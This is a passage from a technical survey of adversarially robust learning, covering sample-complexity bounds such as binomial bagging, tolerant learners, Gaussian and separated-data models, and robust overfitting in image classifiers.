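$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Ordinary learning already needs this many, apart from a constant factor.

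### The leave-one-out counting proof

Hanneke and Shaeiri independently reached the same realizable rate in September 2026 with a method they call binomial bagging. The learner runs RERM on all 2^n subsets of the training sample and outputs 1 wherever at least half of the resulting classifiers do. The method is called binomial because choosing a subset at random amounts to tossing a fair coin for each example.

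Their proof begins with any n examples that some classifier in H labels robustly. They leave out each example in turn, train on the rest, and test the vote on the adversary's versions of the missing example. They prove that at most 60d of these tests fail, however large n is.

1. **Choose a witness for each failure.** If the test on example i fails, there is an input zᵢ in U(xᵢ) that the vote labels wrongly. Fix one such input for each of the q failures.
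2. **Count the wrong classifiers.** The vote in test i comes from the 2^(n−1) subsets that omit example i. At least half of their classifiers are wrong at zᵢ, which is at least a quarter of all 2^n subsets. Averaged over all subsets, a classifier is therefore wrong on at least q/4 of the witnesses.
3. **Find subsets with many errors.** At least 1/16 of all subsets must produce a classifier that is wrong on q/5 or more witnesses. Otherwise, even if each of those classifiers were wrong on all q witnesses, the average would be below q/4.
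4. **Find a common pattern.** By Sauer's lemma, classifiers from H can produce at most (eq/d)^d patterns of errors on the q witnesses, assuming q is at least d. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2^n/(16(eq/d)^d) subsets.
5. **Limit how often it can occur.** If a subset contains example i, its RERM classifier is correct on all of U(xᵢ), including zᵢ. A subset that produces the common pattern must therefore omit every example on whose witness the pattern has an error. There are at least q/5 such examples, so at most 2^(n−q/5) subsets can produce it.

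Comparing the last two counts gives

$$2^{q/5}\le 16\Big(\frac{eq}{d}\Big)^d .$$

The left side grows exponentially in q and the right side only as a power of q, so the inequality fails once q reaches 60d. For d = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610.

The perturbation map U affects only the choice of witnesses. Each failure has one witness, however many inputs U(x) contains, so applying Sauer's lemma requires only the ordinary VC dimension.

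The argument is easy to check on the private-point class for a fixed number of centres. Only one classifier is wrong at each witness, so a test can fail only if that classifier comes from at least a quarter of all subsets. At most four classifiers can come from that many subsets. A classifier that errs near j of the training examples can come only from subsets that omit all j, which are a fraction 2^(−j) of the total. Each of the four classifiers therefore errs near at most two examples, so at most eight tests can fail. RERM alone can do badly on this class at the same sample size.

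When the n examples are independent draws from D, each omitted example is a fresh test of a vote trained on the other n − 1, so the expected population robust risk of that vote is at most 60d/n. For d = 10, about 6,000 examples bring this bound down to 10%, compared with the 3 million for the boosting learner at d* = 2,047. The 3 million figure comes from a high-probability guarantee, but that accounts for little of the difference. To get a high-probability guarantee too, Hanneke and Shaeiri train a vote on the first t examples for every t from about n/4 to n − 1, then take the majority of these votes.

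Both papers disclose the use of AI models in developing the proofs. Hanneke and Shaeiri say that their main technical ideas came from an extensive exchange with ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5.

### When no classifier in the class is perfectly robust

In the agnostic setting, RERM may be wrong on altered versions of its own training examples, so the last step of the counting proof no longer works. Montasser here uses a reduction from the 2019 paper, which finds the largest part of the sample that some classifier in H labels robustly and boosts the bagging learner on that part. The bound is within logarithmic factors of the ordinary rate.

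Hanneke and Shaeiri remove those factors. Their learner scores each input by the share of classifiers that output 1 on it, instead of rounding that share at one half. It builds this score from the first two thirds of the sample, averaging over training sets of different lengths. It then chooses the cutoff between the labels by minimizing the empirical robust risk on the last third.

The proof compares the errors of each RERM classifier on the examples it trained on with its errors on the ones it did not. On the training examples, it does at least as well as the best classifier for the full sample. The difference between the two groups is small because the coin tosses that formed them are random and H has finite VC dimension. If R is the lowest population robust risk in H, the learner's own risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

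$$R+C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R\,(d+\log(1/\delta))}{n}}+\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

where C is a universal constant. It follows that a number of examples of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² is enough to come within ε of R.

The formula also gives faster learning when R is small. With d = 10 and n = 100,000, and ignoring the constant and the confidence term, the excess over R is about 0.46 percentage points if R is 20%, and 0.11 if R is 1%.

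### What the new rates cover

These guarantees hold for every distribution and every perturbation map. They cannot be improved in general, because one possible map is U(x) = {x}, which allows no perturbation and makes robust learning the same as ordinary learning. For a particular family of distributions, such as certain mixtures of Gaussians, robust learning can still take many more examples than ordinary learning, though no more than the general rate allows.

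The rates also concern only the gap in risk between the learned classifier and the best classifier in H. The best classifier's risk can still be high, as in the running example, where it is 0.20.

Running RERM on all 2^n subsets is infeasible for any realistic n. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that, in the realizable setting, on the order of d* + log(n/δ) random subsets are enough for each training set in the final vote. The dual VC dimension d* therefore affects the amount of computation instead of the number of examples. The RERM calls don't depend on one another and can run in parallel, whereas boosting is sequential.

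Montasser proved that the dependence on d* is unavoidable for learners that access H only through calls to RERM. For every d and every sample size, there are classes with d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes at most d* − 1 calls can have population robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, even though some classifier in the class has zero robust risk. For d = 10, 2,046 calls may not be enough.

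The case d = 1, where d* is 3, shows what goes wrong after two calls. Suppose RERM has returned f₁ and f₂, but the perfectly robust classifier is f₃. The input space contains two inputs, u and v, with these labels:

| Classifier | Label of u | Label of v |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 1 | 1 |
| f₃ and all others | 1 | 0 |

Neither f₁ nor f₂ distinguishes u from v, so combining them cannot reveal whether u or v should be labelled 1. The construction repeats this in many separate regions of the input space and scrambles the inputs independently in each, so training examples from one region do not help in another. The adversary replaces an example labelled 1 with u and an example labelled 0 with v, and the learner can only guess the labels. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a majority vote of three classifiers is enough for the optimal rate.

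All these results assume exact RERM, so they do not guarantee that a vote of adversarially trained networks will be robust. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether such votes reduce the robust generalisation gap.

Binomial bagging can also produce a proper learner if H contains a good substitute for the majority vote. How closely a member of H can match the vote is measured by the projection number of H, which is the smallest whole number k ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of classifiers from H, some member of H agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than 1/k of them dissent.

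For thresholds, k is 2, because a majority vote of thresholds is itself a threshold, at their median. For intervals, including the empty one, k is 3. The three intervals given earlier (0.1 to 0.8, 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.8) show that 2 is too small. Their vote is 1 on two separate stretches, and exactly a third of the intervals dissent on each stretch and in the gap between them. If fewer than a third dissented on each of two such stretches, more than a third of the intervals would cover both, and therefore also the gap, where the vote is 0.

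When k is finite, Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain a proper robust learner for the realizable setting that needs a number of examples of order

$$\frac{k\,d\log k+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For thresholds and intervals, staying within the class therefore costs only a constant factor.

### Competing against a larger perturbation set

Before 2026, the exponential bound led researchers to look for an easier version of the problem. In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance* (2022), Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner proposed measuring the learner's risk under the adversary's actual perturbation map U, but comparing it with the best risk in H under a larger map V:

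$$R_U(A(S);D)\le \inf_{h\in H}R_V(h;D)+\varepsilon .$$

Typically U(x) is a ball of radius r and V(x) is a ball of radius (1 + γ)r, where γ is the tolerance. In the running example with r = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, the best threshold has a risk of 0.30 at the larger radius of 0.15. A tolerant learner may therefore have a risk of up to 0.30 + ε at radius 0.1, although 0.20 is possible.

*Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives a simple learner for this problem. In the realizable case, where some classifier in H has zero risk under V, the learner runs RERM once with the larger balls to get a classifier h. It then labels an input z with the majority label that h gives within distance γr of z.

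The smoothing step removes isolated errors, including all the private points of the 2019 construction. For the smoothed classifier to be wrong at some z in U(x), h must be wrong on at least half of the small ball around z, which lies entirely inside V(x). In p dimensions, these errors fill a share of V(x) of at least

$$\frac12\Big(\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\Big)^p .$$

With p = 2 and γ = 0.5, this is 1/18. A finite set of points spread over V(x) is enough to detect any error region of that size, so the theory of finite perturbation sets applies.

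The number of examples is then at most of order d(log d + p log(1 + 1/γ))/ε, up to further logarithmic factors and a term for the confidence level. The bound is almost linear in d, but it can be large when the input dimension p is large. For images with 784 pixels and γ = 0.1, p log(1 + 1/γ) is about 1,880. Montasser's bound does not include this term or require any tolerance, and it compares the learner with the best classifier under the actual adversary.

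Tolerance therefore no longer reduces the number of examples required in the general bounds, but it can reduce computation. The smoothing learner calls RERM once, whereas bagging may need thousands of calls. It also outputs a smoothed version of a single classifier in H, which Ashtiani and colleagues call "almost proper".

Fully proper learning remains impossible in general. Ashtiani and colleagues proved that for any ball radius, dimension and limit on the tolerance, there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn at any tolerance up to that limit. The private-point construction makes this plausible, because enlarging the balls changes none of the robust losses if all the private points lie within r of their centres and the centres are far enough apart.

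### The best rate for a given class and perturbation map

The general rate depends on the VC dimension of H, but a particular perturbation map can require far fewer examples. Suppose H contains every possible classifier, so its VC dimension is infinite, and the adversary can replace any input with any other. The adversary can then make any non-constant classifier err on every example, so only the two constant classifiers matter. In the realizable setting all labels are the same, so one example is enough to choose the correct constant.

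Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, give a less extreme case. The hypotheses are half-spaces through the origin in infinitely many dimensions, and the adversary can change all but d of the features arbitrarily. The VC dimension is again infinite, but a learner can ignore the features the adversary can change and learn a half-space on the remaining d from on the order of d examples.

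They also show that a learner may need to know the perturbation map U beyond the training examples. Suppose the inputs come in triples, each with a centre labelled 1, a centre labelled 0 and a third input z. The class can assign any combination of labels to the third inputs. In each triple, the adversary can move exactly one of the two centres to z. A learner who knows U knows which centre that is, so it can label z correctly without any data. A learner who sees U(x) only for the training examples has to guess in the triples it has not seen, and its expected robust risk can stay at 1/6 or more for any sample size. Adversarial training, the boosting learner and bagging all use U in this limited way, so none can be optimal for every class and perturbation map.

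The 2022 paper constructs a near-optimal learner for each pair. It uses a graph in which every vertex is a set of n examples that some classifier in H labels robustly. An edge joins two sets if they share n − 1 examples and the remaining two have opposite labels and overlapping perturbation sets. The adversary could then submit an input from the overlap, and the n − 1 shared examples would not determine its label. The learner resolves this ambiguity by giving each edge a direction, chosen so that no set of examples accounts for too many errors. In the realizable setting, its expected risk with 2n − 1 examples is at most four times the lowest that any learner can guarantee with n.

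Montasser and colleagues derive from this graph a dimension that is finite exactly when H is robustly learnable under U. In the realizable setting, the dimension determines, up to logarithmic factors, how many examples are needed. They conjectured that the VC dimension bounds it for every perturbation map, and the bagging theorem of 2026 confirms this up to a constant. But the dimension is hard to work out for a given class because the graph can have infinitely many vertices and edges.

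A simpler measure would count how many inputs can have their perturbation sets labelled in every combination, with a single label across each set. This number is a lower bound on what learning requires, but the 2019 paper shows that it can be 0 for a class that is not robustly learnable. In the triples, for example, no centre can take both labels, and no classifier is constant on a perturbation set that contains both centres, so the count is 0. Yet if the learner does not know which centre D will produce in each triple, and the adversary can move either one to z, the learner must learn the label of every z separately.

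The robust shattering dimension, also from the 2019 paper, does count such cases. It is the largest number of inputs z that can each be paired with two examples, one labelled 1 and one labelled 0, that the adversary can move to z, such that the class can robustly fit every choice of one example from each pair. If this dimension is s, learning to within ε in the realizable setting takes at least order s/ε examples, but the paper left open whether a finite s is enough for learning. Hanneke and Shaeiri list the optimal rate for a fixed class and perturbation map as an open problem, together with a 2022 conjecture that a new combinatorial dimension determines this rate.

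## How many examples particular distributions require

The 2026 rates hold for every distribution, but on a particular family of distributions robust learning can still take far more examples than ordinary learning. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives the best-known example. In this section, d is the number of input coordinates, and the adversary can change each coordinate by up to r unless the text gives another measure.

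### The Gaussian model

The labels 1 and −1 are equally likely. An input with label y is a d-dimensional Gaussian with mean yθ and variance σ² in every coordinate. The learner does not know the vector θ, which has length √d and therefore coordinates of typical size 1. The noise level σ is a constant times d^(1/4), so each coordinate alone gives little information about the label when d is large.

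Schmidt and colleagues proved three results for suitable constants:

- **Ordinary error.** A single example (x, y) is enough for an error of at most 1%, with high probability. The classifier gives a new input z the sign of yx·z.
- **Robust error, upper bound.** For radii between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, the average of yᵢxᵢ over 64r²√d examples gives a linear classifier with a robust error of at most 1%.
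- **Robust error, lower bound.** With fewer than order r²√d/log d examples, every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of at least (1 − 1/d)/2, practically the same as a constant classifier. The expectation includes a random draw of θ.

At a constant radius, robust learning takes about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, while ordinary learning takes one. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so √d is about 55.

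That figure shows how the cost grows, but it is not a count of images, because the constants in the theorems are loose. In its explicit form, the lower bound rules out learning from one example only when d reaches about 26 million, even at the highest noise level for which one example still gives 1% ordinary error. The averaging classifier's error can be calculated directly at that noise level. With r = 1/4 and every coordinate of θ equal to 1 or −1, typical values are:

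| Dimension d | √d | Ordinary error after one example | Robust error after one example | Examples for 1% robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 55 | 1% | 49% | 5 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 1% | almost 100% | 208 |

In the first row, someone who knew θ could achieve a robust error below 10^(−17). The adversarial Bayes risk is therefore practically zero, and the only difficulty is learning θ.

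### Why accuracy is cheap and robustness is not

The averaging classifier's weights are w = θ + (σ/√n)g, where g is standard Gaussian noise. After one example with d = 3,072, the noise in each weight is nearly five times the size of the signal, and the angle between w and θ is 78 degrees. The classifier is still 99% accurate because the noise in the weights is independent of the noise in a new input, so their products have random signs and largely cancel when summed. These products contribute about σ²√(d/n) to the score, while θ contributes about d. When σ² is of order √d, one example is enough to make θ's contribution the larger one.

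An adversary prevents this cancellation by moving each coordinate against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by r‖w‖₁, which is about 0.8rσd/√n when noise dominates the weights. The signal d is larger than this loss only if n exceeds about 0.64r²σ², which is of order r²√d. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar heuristic comparison.

The lower bound must also hold for every other algorithm. Schmidt and colleagues draw θ from a standard Gaussian. Given n examples, the best estimate of θ is the average of yᵢxᵢ multiplied by n/(n + σ²). Conditional on those examples, a new input with label 1 is Gaussian around this estimate, and a new input with label −1 is Gaussian around its negative, with the same spread. If no coordinate of the estimate exceeds r in absolute value, the adversary can subtract the estimate from inputs labelled 1 and add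 it to inputs labelled −1. Both classes then have the same distribution, so no classifier can tell them apart.

A typical coordinate of the estimate has size √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of d coordinates is about √(2 log d) times as large. The attack therefore works until n is of order r²σ²/log d, which explains the logarithm in the bound. The adversary needs only the training sample, so the same shift defeats every classifier trained on it. The bound also applies to an adversary who moves the class means, rather than individual inputs, by up to r in each coordinate.

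*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) proves an analogous gap for a broader family of Gaussian models. It is less clear whether real images behave this way. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may have much less noise, or that an algorithm may succeed on the values of θ that occur in practice while failing on most others. Such an algorithm would have prior information about θ, for example through its architecture.

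### Binary inputs

Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which robustness requires no extra examples. Every coordinate of the input and of θ is 1 or −1. Coordinate i of an input with label y equals yθᵢ with probability 1/2 + τ and −yθᵢ otherwise. As in the Gaussian model, one example is enough for 1% ordinary error if τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4). For d = 3,072, their bound requires τ of about 0.17, so each coordinate equals yθᵢ about 67% of the time.

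In this setting, learning a robust linear classifier at radii of order τ takes on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. At radii above 3τ, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 1/6, however much data the learner has.

A simple non-linear step before classification removes the problem. It replaces every non-negative coordinate with 1 and every negative coordinate with −1. An adversary who can change each coordinate by less than 1 cannot move it across zero, so this step restores the original input exactly. The classifier learned from one example then has the same error with and without the adversary.

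Schmidt and colleagues found that a fixed thresholding layer substantially reduced the number of images a network needed for robust accuracy on MNIST, whose images are nearly black and white. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values. Their Gaussian and Bernoulli data models need similar numbers of examples for ordinary accuracy but different numbers for robust accuracy, so the number needed for robustness can't be inferred from the number needed for ordinary accuracy.

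### Data with a gap between the classes

The Gaussian classes overlap, but robust learning can require more examples than ordinary learning even when classes do not. In a variant of the one-dimensional example, D is uniform over the intervals from 0 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 1. Every threshold strictly between 0.4 and 0.6 has zero ordinary error, but with r = 0.1 only the threshold at 0.5 has zero robust error.

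A learner that puts the threshold halfway between the closest training points of opposite labels makes no errors on unperturbed inputs once it has seen both labels. Its threshold is usually slightly off 0.5 because the training points do not lie exactly at the edges of the gap. With n training examples, the expected robust error is about 1/(2n), or 0.5% for 100 examples.

Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, showed that the number of extra examples needed for robustness grows with the dimension d. They considered distributions for which some linear classifier has zero robust risk at radius r. Let the margin be the largest possible distance between a separating hyperplane and the input nearest to it, and let ρ be the Euclidean diameter of the data divided by the margin. The maximum-margin classifier, whose hyperplane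 is as far as possible from the closest of the n training points, has an expected ordinary error of at most order ρ²/n. This bound does not depend on d when ρ is constant.

For robust error, they proved that for every algorithm and every n, some distribution in this family forces an expected error of at least order

$$\frac{d}{n}.$$

The result holds for every ρ above 20 and for perturbations measured in any l_p norm with p greater than 1. An accurate classifier can use any hyperplane in the gap. When the gap leaves no room beyond r, a robust classifier needs a hyperplane with almost exactly the right position and tilt. Finding it takes training examples near the edges of the classes, and the number needed grows with d.

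A wider gap restores the rate that requires fewer examples. In one dimension, suppose D produces no inputs between 0.35 and 0.65. Every threshold between 0.45 and 0.55 is perfectly robust at r = 0.1, and the halfway threshold falls outside that range in fewer than one in a million samples of 100 examples.

In higher dimensions, Bhattacharjee and colleagues adapt the perceptron, a classical algorithm that corrects its weights after each mistake. Their version applies the worst allowed perturbation to each training example. If the current classifier mislabels the perturbed input, the algorithm adds that input times its correct label to the weights. The expected robust error is at most of order ρᵣ²/n, where ρᵣ is the ratio of the data's diameter to its margin after each input is replaced by its whole perturbation set.

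The formula does not contain d explicitly, but if every coordinate can change by up to r, the expansion can add up to 2r√d to the Euclidean diameter. For CIFAR-10 at r = 0.031, that is about 3.4, compared with a diameter of up to 55 for pixel values between 0 and 1. The expansion also reduces the margin, so ρᵣ can still be large if little of the margin remains.

### Sharp rates for Gaussian classes

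Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, extended the Gaussian analysis to any covariance matrix shared by both classes and to any closed, convex perturbation set that is symmetric about the origin. They measure difficulty by letting the adversary move the two class means as close together as possible. Call the remaining distance A, measured in standard deviations of the noise. The lowest possible robust error is Q(A/2), where Q is again the upper tail of the normal distribution. The best guaranteed excess over this minimum is of order

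$$e^{-A^2/8}\,\frac dn,$$

apart from lower-order terms in A.

The lower bound holds because an adversary who moves the means to distance A leaves the learner with an ordinary classification problem at that distance, so robust learning is at least as hard as that problem. For the upper bound, Dan and colleagues estimate the means and covariance, compute the adversary's best shift of the estimated means, and use the best linear classifier for the shifted classes.

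Without an adversary, the same formula applies with the original distance S in place of A. The adversary therefore leaves the dependence on d/n unchanged but multiplies the excess error by roughly e^((S² − A²)/8). For the earlier pair of Gaussians with means at distance 2 from the origin and a Euclidean radius of 0.5, S is 4, A is 3 and the factor is about 2.4. With means at distance 10 and a radius of 2, the factor is about 66 million, although the excess error is extremely small with or without the adversary. Dan and colleagues show that the factor can be exponential in d when the means and the radius are large enough.

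These rates apply to large samples. The estimator inverts an estimated covariance matrix, so it needs more than d examples, whereas the gap that Schmidt and colleagues describe appears with far fewer than d.

As the sample grows, the averaging classifier's weights approach the direction that is best without an adversary, which may not be the most robust one. On the earlier distribution with one strong and 100 weak coordinates, its risk would stay above the adversarial Bayes risk however large the sample, while the risk of Dan and colleagues' estimator would approach that minimum. Their simulations in 50 dimensions show the same pattern, with the averaging classifier's excess error levelling off above zero.

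### Replacing labels with unlabelled inputs

The missing examples in the Gaussian model do not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, adjusted the noise so that n₀ labelled examples are enough for an ordinary error of at most 1/3. If d is large enough relative to n₀, a robust error of at most 0.1% takes

$$4r^2n_0\sqrt{\frac d{n_0}}$$

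labelled examples. They proved that n₀ labelled examples also suffice if the learner has 72 times this number of unlabelled inputs.

In self-training, the learner first averages the labelled examples, uses the resulting classifier to label the unlabelled inputs, and then averages those inputs, each multiplied by its assigned label. If two thirds of the assigned labels are correct, the correct and incorrect ones partly cancel, and the average is about θ/3 plus noise that shrinks as the number of inputs grows. A linear classifier without an offset depends only on the direction of its weights, so θ/3 gives the same classifier as θ.

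Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) independently proved in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that one labelled example and on the order of r²√d unlabelled inputs are enough for a robust error of at most 1% in the original model. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion for a Gaussian mixture.

The unlabelled inputs should come from the right distribution. Carmon and colleagues considered a mixture in which only a fraction α of the unlabelled inputs are relevant and the rest are pure noise. The number of relevant inputs required grows by a factor of 1/α, so the total number of unlabelled inputs grows by a factor of 1/α². If one input in ten is relevant, the learner needs 100 times as many in total.

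An experiment on SVHN used 531,000 additional images, with their labels removed, for robust self-training. Robust accuracy rose by 4 to 10 percentage points over training on the 73,000 labelled images alone, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point. Self-training depends on an initial classifier that is already fairly accurate, so the result concerns the additional examples needed for robustness, not those needed to learn the labels.

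### Why robustness can still have no extra cost in general

Hanneke and Shaeiri note the contrast between their theorem, under which robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning in the distribution-free setting, and the gap Schmidt and colleagues found. The theorem compares the hardest distribution for robust learning with the hardest distribution for ordinary learning, which may be different distributions. Schmidt and colleagues compare the two tasks on one Gaussian family, where ordinary learning needs unusually few examples.

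Ordinary learning of half-spaces already requires many examples in the worst case. Half-spaces can label the d + 1 corners of a simplex in every possible way, so the label of one corner gives no information about the others. If one corner has most of the probability and the others share a total of a few times ε, the learner needs order d/ε examples to see enough of the other corners. With d = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, this is about 307,000 examples, ignoring constants. In the Gaussian model, every example gives information about all of θ, and the requirements of one example and order √d examples are both far below the worst case.

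The margin bound also accounts for the difference. If the corners of a regular simplex are split evenly between the labels, ρ² is about 2d, so the bound ρ²/n is of order d/n. Requiring ρ to be constant excludes such distributions, so ordinary learning needs few examples. But for some distributions with constant ρ, robust learning still needs as many examples as in the worst case.

| Family of distributions | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
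|---|---|---|
| Any distribution on which some half-space has zero robust risk | d/ε | d/ε |
| The same, with constant ρ | 1/ε | d/ε |
| The same, with constant ρᵣ | 1/ε | 1/ε |
| Gaussian model, for 1% error | 1 | r²√d, up to a logarithm |
| Binary model with thresholding, for 1% error | 1 | 1 |

The entries omit constants and the confidence level. Schmidt and colleagues left open in 2018 whether the gap between ordinary and robust learning could exceed √d. The second row shows that it can, reaching order d on separated data. The gap cannot grow faster than that for half-spaces at a fixed accuracy, because order d examples are enough for robust learning on every distribution.

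## Neural networks that are robust on training data but not on new data

Adversarial training can produce neural networks with almost no robust error on their training images but a large robust error on new ones. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a wide residual network, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy was almost perfect on the training images but only 47% on test images, about 50 percentage points lower. It labelled about 87% of the unaltered test images correctly, so it failed mainly in robustness. On MNIST, the same method reached about 90% robust test accuracy, with a small gap between training and test. These robust accuracies come from PGD attacks, so the true values may be lower.

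### Robust overfitting

Ordinary networks usually keep improving on test data, or at least get no worse, when training continues after they have fitted the training data. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that after a certain point in adversarial training, further training lowers the robust error on the training images but raises it on the test images, which they called robust overfitting.

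They repeated a standard CIFAR-10 experiment in which the learning rate, the size of each parameter update, drops after 100 and 150 passes through the data. Robust test error reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first drop and then climbed to 51.4%. The same pattern appeared on three other datasets, including CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes:

| Dataset | Largest pixel change | Lowest robust test error during training | Robust test error at the end |
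|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Choosing the stopping point on the test images would bias the result, so Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to choose it. A smaller network stopped at the point chosen with these images had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% at the point where that error was lowest.

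With early stopping, plain adversarial training reached a robust error of 42.3% on CIFAR-10, slightly below the 43.4% published for TRADES with the same architecture and attack. Researchers had regarded TRADES, a method that balances ordinary and robust error, as a clear improvement on plain adversarial training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

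Other common remedies for overfitting did worse than early stopping. Penalties on large weights, masking part of each image and blending pairs of images ended with robust errors between 48.8% and 55.2%. Self-training on 500,000 extra unlabelled images was the only addition that clearly improved on early stopping. It brought the lowest robust error down to 40.2%, although the error fluctuated widely from one training pass to the next.

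*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (Wei, Guo and Wang, 2025) proposes that robust overfitting happens because the network comes to rely less on features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. A wheel helps the network tell a car from a frog, but it also raises the score for "truck". Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have.

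To test this, they measured how much each internal feature contributed to the score of the correct class on attacked test images, and compared these contributions between classes. In a CIFAR-10 run of 200 passes, the overlap between classes grew until the network was most robust, at pass 108, and then shrank. Both robust overfitting and the loss of overlap were milder at an attack radius of 2/255 than at 8/255.

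Their account also fits the success of knowledge distillation, in which the network learns partly from another network's graded scores instead of only from a single correct label. Those scores can rate a car as somewhat like a truck. With distillation, the overlap hardly changed between the best point in training and the end, and robust overfitting was weaker. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because distillation may help for other reasons.

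Early stopping only partly solves the problem. On CIFAR-10, it lowers robust test error by about 8 percentage points, to 43%.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed 186 RobustBench models, all from 2024 or earlier. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 75.28% robust accuracy for pixel changes of up to 8/255, and 93.6% ordinary accuracy. The 98 models in that category averaged 53.4% robust accuracy. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, reached 74.97% robust accuracy with a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns which patches to combine.

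RobustBench records accuracy only on test images, so it does not show the robust generalization gap. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) measured the gap with certificates instead of attacks. It used 1-Lipschitz networks, in which a large enough lead in the correct class's score guarantees that no permitted perturbation changes the label. For Euclidean perturbations of up to 36/255, or about 0.14, one network was certifiably correct on 93% of the CIFAR-10 training images and 62% of the test images. This gap is 31 percentage points, even though the perturbations are much weaker than those on the leaderboard.

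### Too few training examples

The √d gap for Gaussian data suggests that CIFAR-10 may be too small for robust learning. Prach and Lampert constructed a more extreme case, in which ordinary learning is trivial but robust learning takes a number of examples exponential in the dimension d.

The first d − 1 coordinates of each input are random signs, 1 or −1. An unknown function φ assigns a label to every pattern of signs. The last coordinate has the same sign as the label but a small magnitude δ. An ordinary learner can predict the label from the last coordinate without error. An adversary who can move the input by δ can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to compute φ from the other coordinates. Such a classifier exists because small perturbations cannot reverse their signs.

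The sample gives the value of φ only for the patterns it contains. If φ is equally likely to be any function, a learner can predict the labels of the other patterns no better than chance. With 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the construction uses 23 dimensions and about 4.2 million patterns. The sample covers at most 1.2% of them, so every learning algorithm has an average robust error of at least 49.4%.

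This agrees with the distribution-free rates of 2026. The robust classifiers in this example can label all 2^(d−1) patterns in every possible way, so their VC dimension is at least 2^(d−1), and the number of examples needed grows in proportion to it.

**Evidence from images.** CIFAR-10 has something in common with this construction. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained networks on selected components:

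| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified accuracy on training images | 1-Lipschitz network, certified accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The components in the second row vary so little that a small perturbation can hide their information about the label, yet an ordinary network can use them to classify 85% of test images correctly. The first 16 components vary a lot, but what a network learns from them generalizes poorly to new images. A 1-Lipschitz network trained on these 16 components, without the random cropping and flipping used in the table, was certifiably correct on 97% of the training images.

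Prach and Lampert also trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, with more passes through the smaller subsets to keep the amount of computation the same. Each doubling of the data raised certified test accuracy by about 5 percentage points. More computation on the same data helped much less. They found a similar relationship between data and accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-100, although accuracy rises more slowly near chance level and near 100%.

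**Generated images.** Researchers now extend CIFAR-10 with images from diffusion models, which generate new pictures in the style of a dataset. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images while keeping the network and the length of training fixed. Test accuracy under a PGD attack was 56.9% with real images alone, 73.8% with 90% generated images drawn from a set of 50 million, and 73.6% with generated images alone.

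The extra images also seem to prevent robust overfitting. Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping, and when they trained a network three times as long, its robust test accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 71.3% to 72.5%. Rice and colleagues had found that longer training on the original 50,000 images reduced robustness.

### Networks that are too small

A network may also lack the capacity to represent a robust classifier. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) compares the size a ReLU network needs for low robust error on a sample with the size it needs on a distribution.

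For the sample, moderate size is enough. If there are N training points in d dimensions, the two classes are well separated and the attack radius is less than a quarter of the distance between them, about Nd parameters suffice for zero robust training error, up to logarithmic factors. For CIFAR-10, Nd is about 150 million, well within the size of networks that researchers train. (The later bounds on robust memorization are smaller at low radii.)

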